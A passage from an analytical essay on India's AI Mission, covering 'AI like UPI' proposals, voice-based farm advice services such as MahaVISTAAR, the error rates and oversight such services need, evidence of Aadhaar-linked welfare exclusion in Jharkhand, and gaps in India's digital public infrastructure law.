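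Others used the comparison with UPI for different things. On 17 February 2026, Vaishnaw promised an "AI like UPI" model for farmers, small firms, teachers and health workers. Business Today's *AI Mission 2.0 To Launch 'AI Like UPI' Model* (2026) describes this as a set of secure, tested AI tools that people can use freely and build on, which is closer to an app store than to a payment network. At the summit the next day, he promised a common structure for AI models, which is much closer to Singh's idea. According to Deccan Chronicle, he also said there that some of the Mission's tools would be free for a large part of the population.

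Avataar, the company behind one of the Mission's video models, offers a third version. Its *Unified AI Interface (UAI)* (2026) uses the slogan "The UPI for AI" and describes the project as part of the IndiaAI Mission. The interface is for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. A farmer's agent could use it to find an agent run by a government office, check that it was genuine, receive permission for one specific task, and keep a cryptographic receipt. The two agents would deal with each other directly, without a central platform.

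These designs could fit together, but they would need different rules. Singh's layer has to allocate chips and models, someone has to test the tools in Vaishnaw's collection, and the agents in Avataar's network have to identify and trust one another. By December 2026 there was no sign of a public technical specification or a working service for any of them. Avataar advertises a five-step protocol and a four-layer design, but these descriptions lack the detail another company would need to build compatible software.

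### How it compares with UPI

UPI standardises an instruction to move money from one account to another. The task is narrow, and the result is the same whichever bank carries it out. AI models are not interchangeable in this way. Two models can give different readings of the same X-ray, so a hospital that switches models has to test its tool again, even if both models connect to it in a similar way. A protocol could standardise requests, permissions and billing, but not the quality of the answers.

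UPI also has a clear operator, NPCI, but neither Singh nor Vaishnaw named an equivalent for AI in their February statements. NPCI announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia around the same time, but Deccan Chronicle describes the partnership's purpose as AI for payments, not a network for AI. If Avataar ran the interface, it would set rules for a market in which it also sells models, much as NPCI competes with the apps it regulates.

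The greatest difference is that UPI was useful only if many banks joined, whereas an X-ray company needs one good model and somewhere to run it, and gains little when a rival model joins. Sarvam's Token Factory already offers part of the convenience, and the statistics office connected its data through an existing protocol. A national standard would have to offer something these lack, such as access to subsidised chips or government data.

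Some of the savings Singh hopes for have come without a standard. In StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*, David Menezes of EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that has built several public AI services, says that an advice tool for the dairy cooperative Amul took three weeks to launch, compared with nine months for an earlier farming service in Maharashtra. Menezes credits Amul's well-organised data and the design and safety measures that the team reused from Maharashtra. He estimates that the model accounts for only about 30% of a project's success, with data quality, institutional backing and trust making up the rest. That figure is one practitioner's guess, but the Amul case supports Singh's view that teams should not keep solving the same problems. It also suggests that publishing good designs and tidy data may prevent much of this repetition.

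### Whether a common protocol prevents concentration

UPI shows that an open network can still end up with a few dominant firms. Two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, carry about three-quarters of its volume, and their main owners, Walmart and Google, are American. At least one of the apps must therefore be well over the 30% limit that NPCI announced in 2020 for any app's share of payments. NPCI gave the leading apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to 2024 and again to 2026.

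The common protocol prevents the leading apps from trapping their customers, because a PhonePe user can pay someone who uses any other app and can leave PhonePe without changing bank. But it did not make it cheap to attract customers. The government abolished merchant fees on ordinary UPI payments in 2020, which made it hard for a small app to earn enough to compete with companies that could afford years of losses. Free AI tools like those Vaishnaw promised could have a similar effect on startups selling rival tools.

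The pressure towards concentration is likely to be stronger in AI, because a leading model costs far more to build than a payment app. Abrar reports that the DEPA handbook warns that the market will favour large companies even more without its framework. Wider access to hospital and bank data would help a startup that has none, but it would also help large companies, and the company with the most chips could do the most with it.

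An orchestration layer could even create a new point of control. UPI users choose their own app, but Singh's layer is meant to choose a model for developers, so whoever writes the selection rule will decide which companies get the business. If the layer is built, the government should publish that rule, let developers override it, and bar the operator from favouring its own models.

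## Voice services for people who are not online

Singh sees chips, datasets and models only as a means of bringing the 500 million Indians outside the digital economy into it, mostly by letting them speak to AI services. He told Voice&Data that about 900 million people already use the internet.

### Who is missing, and how Singh would count them

Singh argues that language and typing keep people offline more than a lack of internet connections does. Web addresses are mostly in English, and even on a site that offers Hindi, a visitor may need some English to find the button that changes the language. Many people are uncomfortable typing, and a captcha can stop them from using a site. A service that people can phone and talk to in their mother tongue avoids these obstacles. Singh expects such services to raise productivity and incomes, though that is much harder to predict than whether people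 will call.

The 900 million and the 500 million add up to nearly the whole population, so the 500 million presumably include infants and young children. The number of adults a voice service could bring in is therefore well below 500 million, though still very large.

Inc42's *100 Mn Indians Using Our Services Is Our Current Goal* (2026) reports Singh's nearer goal of 100 million users, about 7% of the population. People who are already online, such as a shopkeeper who uses UPI every day, count towards that goal, so the Mission could reach it without bringing anyone new online. Testing Singh's larger claim would require asking callers whether they had used an online service before.

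Singh also wants AI tools that screen for tuberculosis or tutor students, and farm advice services like Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR, to go straight to "population scale". "We are not looking at pilots or proof-of-concepts," he told Voice&Data, arguing that pilots often never mature. Small trials do often end when their funding runs out, but they also let a team find problems, such as software that cannot follow a local dialect, while these affect a thousand farmers rather than a million. Expanding district by district, with a commitment to continue if the results are good, would meet Singh's objection and still test the software.

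### A farmer's phone call

In December 2025 Singh described farmers getting crop advice in their own language from a toll-free line. Maharashtra has a similar service called MahaVISTAAR. The state's agriculture department built it with EkStep Foundation and other partners, according to Elets eGov, and launched it as an app in May 2025. AgroSpectrum India reports that the state later added a version that works over an ordinary phone call, for people who cannot read well or have no smartphone.

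If a farmer calls to ask how much pesticide to mix into a 15-litre tank, speech-recognition software turns the recording into Marathi text. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), MahaVISTAAR then translates the question if necessary and searches trusted sources, such as research institutes and the agriculture department. It returns a short answer suited to the farmer's village or district, and speech software reads it aloud.

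The search makes the system more reliable because the language model can work from an approved document instead of relying on its training. But a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong. The Marathi words for 15 (*pandhara*) and 50 (*pannas*) begin alike, and if the software confuses them, the farmer may get a dose more than three times too strong, even if the system finds the right document and reads it correctly. If recognition, translation, search and writing each succeed 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, only about 81% of callers get a correct answer.

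In many Indian languages, the early steps work least well. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which collects technical lessons from several such projects, lists among the main obstacles speech recognition and translation in "low-resource" languages, which have few recordings and texts for software to learn from. To illustrate the gap, Singh told Swissnex that the English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles and estimated that the Hindi one has 150,000 to 200,000.

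Bhashini, the government's language programme, tries to fill that gap. According to Pachouri and Malhotra's *AI for public good*, a division of the IT ministry runs it and offers developers datasets, models and ready-made translation tools. Volunteers contribute some of the data through a website called Bhashadaan, or "language donation". They read sentences aloud, transcribe recordings, translate sentences or label images, and other volunteers check the results. Recordings with matching text can train speech recognition, and translated sentences can train translation software.

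Volunteers reading prepared sentences at home sound little like farmers calling from windy fields. In Carnegie India's *For People, Planet, and Progress* (2026), Charukeshi Bhatt praises the volunteer project Bhashadaan but argues that collecting language data needs continuous, paid work with farmers, traders and health workers. She cites research from Africa in which native speakers found digitised versions of their languages alien because the texts came largely from government documents and legislation. Paying people to record everyday speech would probably help the 500 million people Singh cites more than expanding a computing pool that is mostly idle.

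Bhashini is perhaps the part of Singh's plan most like Aadhaar or UPI, because it does a fairly narrow job that several services can reuse. MahaVISTAAR uses it, and so does Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that answers questions about PM-Kisan, the central government's income support for farmers. Kisan e-Mitra works in 11 languages, according to Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*. When volunteers improve the Marathi data, every service that uses Marathi can benefit.

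### What the usage figures count

Reported figures for MahaVISTAAR's reach differ. Maharashtra's agriculture minister told the state assembly in June 2026 that 40 lakh (4 million) farmers used it, according to IANS's *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech* (2026). But Pawar (2026) wrote in *AI Farmer* in mid-June that the app had just passed 10 lakh (1 million). In August the World Bank, which supports the project, reported more than 3 million downloads.

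The higher totals seem closer to the truth, judging by Pawar's own district figures. Six districts around Nagpur had about 4.75 lakh registrations in total, and Maharashtra has 36 districts. If the rest signed up at a similar rate, the state would have nearly 29 lakh. The lower figure may come from the app store, where Google displays "10 lakh+" downloads until an app reaches 50 lakh.

None of these totals shows how many people ask questions, or how often. The minister also reported 1.56 crore (15.6 million) successful advisory calls, but these were automated messages to farmers. Downloads don't show that the app reached people who were offline, since anyone who installs it already has a smartphone and a data connection. The phone line is the better test of Singh's claim, but the state has not given a comparable count of its callers.

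Kisan e-Mitra was handling over 20,000 questions a day by April 2025 and had answered 92 lakh in total, according to Apolitical's *Kisan e-Mitra*. Many of these questions are about payments from a single scheme, where the farmer wants a fact from a government record. Answering them is easier than diagnosing a diseased plant and is a good place to start.

The central government launched its own farm advice service, Bharat-VISTAAR, on 17 February 2026 with a budget of Rs 150 crore. Farmers can use an app or a website, or dial 155261 from any phone, Tech Observer reports. According to ChiniMandi's *‘Bharat-VISTAAR’ launched*, the phone assistant worked only in Hindi and English at launch, but the service was linked to Maharashtra's phone line, which offered help in Marathi, and to the dairy cooperative Amul's system, which offered it in Gujarati. In November, the Telugu daily Andhrajyothy reported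 that Telangana was moving to offer the service in Telugu. Linking regional services fits the DPI idea well, because a state can build for its own farmers without starting a rival national system. The "140M+ farmers" in the title of NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* is roughly the number of farms in India, so it refers to the farmers the service is meant to reach, not those using it.

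The Mission's own applications are at an earlier stage. When the Mission was first inviting proposals for foundation models, Singh said it planned to deploy 25 AI applications, according to an article carried by the Wadhwani Foundation. In August 2026 the government told parliament that 11 hackathons and innovation challenges had produced 62 prototypes and 20 solutions deployed in public institutions, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*.

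Twenty is close to Singh's 25, but "deployed" could mean a national service or a tool in one office. The reply as reported gives no number of users, so it cannot show progress towards 100 million. The 62 prototypes also fit poorly with Singh's impatience with pilots, though competitions normally produce more ideas than anyone should deploy.

### When the advice is wrong

The people Singh most wants to reach are the least able to catch a mistake. When a UPI payment fails, the customer and the shopkeeper both find out within moments, but the effects of bad crop advice may take weeks to show, and by then the farmer can't easily tell them from the effects of bad weather. Bhatt warns that a model with little training in a language can give fluent answers whose reasoning comes from elsewhere, and that people without the means to check may never notice. A farmer using the MahaVISTAAR app can at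 least see where an answer came from. On a phone call, the service would have to read the source aloud, and few callers could look it up.

Singh acknowledged in a December 2025 speech that AI models "can hallucinate or mislead" and said that "human oversight is essential," IANS reported. He did not explain who would provide that oversight or at what point.

An older government service, Kisan Sarathi, shows how many questions human experts can handle. According to PIB, it sends farmers' calls to agricultural scientists, who can see each caller's history. The service has 4,767 scientists and 2.95 crore registered farmers, and it has handled 19.21 lakh queries since 2021, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). That is roughly 1,000 queries a day, or one per scientist every four or five days.

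If MahaVISTAAR's 40 lakh users each asked one question a month, it would receive about 133,000 questions a day. The same scientists would each have to review 28 answers a day on top of their research, or about 700 a day at Singh's target of 100 million users. Nobody can approve every answer at this scale before a farmer hears it, so oversight has to take another form.

Experts can approve the documents that the system searches. They can also write test questions with agreed answers, as the smallholder projects did, and run them before each new version goes live. After launch, they can check a random sample of its answers. If 3% of answers in a language were seriously wrong, checking 1,000 would estimate the rate to within about one percentage point. The system can also pass risky questions, such as those about pesticide doses or sick animals, to a person, but passing on even 1% of those 133,000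 daily questions would more than double Kisan Sarathi's present load.

Sampling reveals an error only after the farmer has heard it. MahaVISTAAR, which has made 1.56 crore advisory calls, could limit the damage by calling people back with a correction. It would need to record who received which answer, which raises privacy questions.

Imperfect advice may still be better than what farmers get now. Urmila Devi, a farmer in Uttar Pradesh, told the World Bank that she used to depend on someone else whenever her crop had a problem. Farmers often have to ask the pesticide seller, who has an interest in making a sale. In the same June speech, Maharashtra's minister announced a ban on dealers forcing farmers to buy unapproved products along with subsidised fertiliser. Only a field trial can show whether the phone line, despite its errors, serves farmers better than local advice, which is also fallible.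 The state could promote the service in randomly chosen villages first, then compare harvests and pesticide spending there with those in other villages. No such independent evaluation of MahaVISTAAR appears to exist yet.

### Aadhaar and the ration shops of Jharkhand

Voice services are expanding from giving advice to helping people get benefits. Bharat-VISTAAR lets farmers check payments and register complaints, and the World Bank reports that Maharashtra next wants MahaVISTAAR to help fill in forms for direct benefit payments. A mistake on a form could cost a family money that the state owes it. India has had similar problems with Aadhaar, the first of Singh's precedents.

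The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, which began requiring a fingerprint check before families could collect subsidised grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies this change through an experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. The economists randomised which areas introduced the check first and compared them with similar areas that still used the old system.

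The fingerprint check alone did not reduce how much grain went missing. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average family, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits. The state then used the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and reduced its deliveries accordingly. Much less grain went missing after that, but some shops no longer had the stock their records implied, so their customers went short. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the whole period.

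Jharkhand was also cancelling the ration cards of what it called "ghost beneficiaries". Removing false names from the rolls is the main official argument for using Aadhaar in welfare, since middlemen use those names to steal food meant for the poor. But a survey by the same economists, reported by The Wire, found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households.

Economists disagree about how to sum this up. The study's published abstract reports both a fall in corruption and harm to beneficiaries. Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call this summary misleading. They see "pain without gain", arguing that the cuts to shops' grain were short-lived and that the fingerprint check achieved nothing on its own. The study's authors have defended their reading. Both sides accept that many people with a right to food lost it, which is the finding that matters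 for a claim about inclusion.

Biometrics do not always have this effect. Muralidharan and colleagues also reviewed their earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, where the state used biometric smartcards to pay pensions and public works wages. Payments became faster and less corrupt without shutting people out. The design of the smartcard programme seems to have made the difference, and the first of their policy suggestions is to build in safeguards.

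According to *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025), UIDAI has repeatedly told other agencies not to deny genuine beneficiaries essential services for lacking an Aadhaar number, and has threatened legal action. The paper says UIDAI had to do this because complaints were so common. Aadhaar is inclusive in that nearly everyone has a number, but a family with a number can still fail to get its rations.

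A phone line can't do this kind of harm if farmers are free to ignore it. But it could if an office closed its counter because the AI service existed, or if callers had no other way to complain when the software misheard their dialect. Before voice services handle benefits, the government should guarantee that people can still reach a human official and that no claim is rejected because a call failed.

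### What the law requires

No Indian law gives that guarantee for DPI as a whole. Rajkotwala and Jadhav argued in September 2026 that calling a service DPI places no new duties on its operator, because no statute defines DPI. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers notice, consent and security once a system is running, but it does not generally require anyone to show before launch that the system works as its sponsors describe. Only organisations that the government separately designates as "Significant Data Fiduciaries" must carry out yearly impact assessments and audits.

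Their main example is Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to check in airline passengers. The government maintained that passengers' data was stored on their own devices and shared only with airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the original app was also sending data to Amazon servers linked to the private company that built it. No one had been required to commission an independent check, and millions of people had already used the system.

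An AI advice line needs a further safeguard because the data protection act covers how a caller's information is handled, not whether the answer is true. An operator could comply fully with the act and still tell a farmer to use three times the right amount of pesticide. A DPI law that took AI into account would need to require testing in each language before launch, published error rates, and a way for callers to reach a person.

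Singh said the government was setting up an AI Safety Institute to test systems for bias, privacy and reliability. According to the Carnegie India collection, thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam, promised at the New Delhi summit to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages. That promise is voluntary, and testing a general model would not show whether a Marathi phone line gives a farmer the right dose. That would require testing the whole call, from the farmer's question to the spoken answer, and no statute on digital public infrastructure currently makes anyone responsible for doing so.
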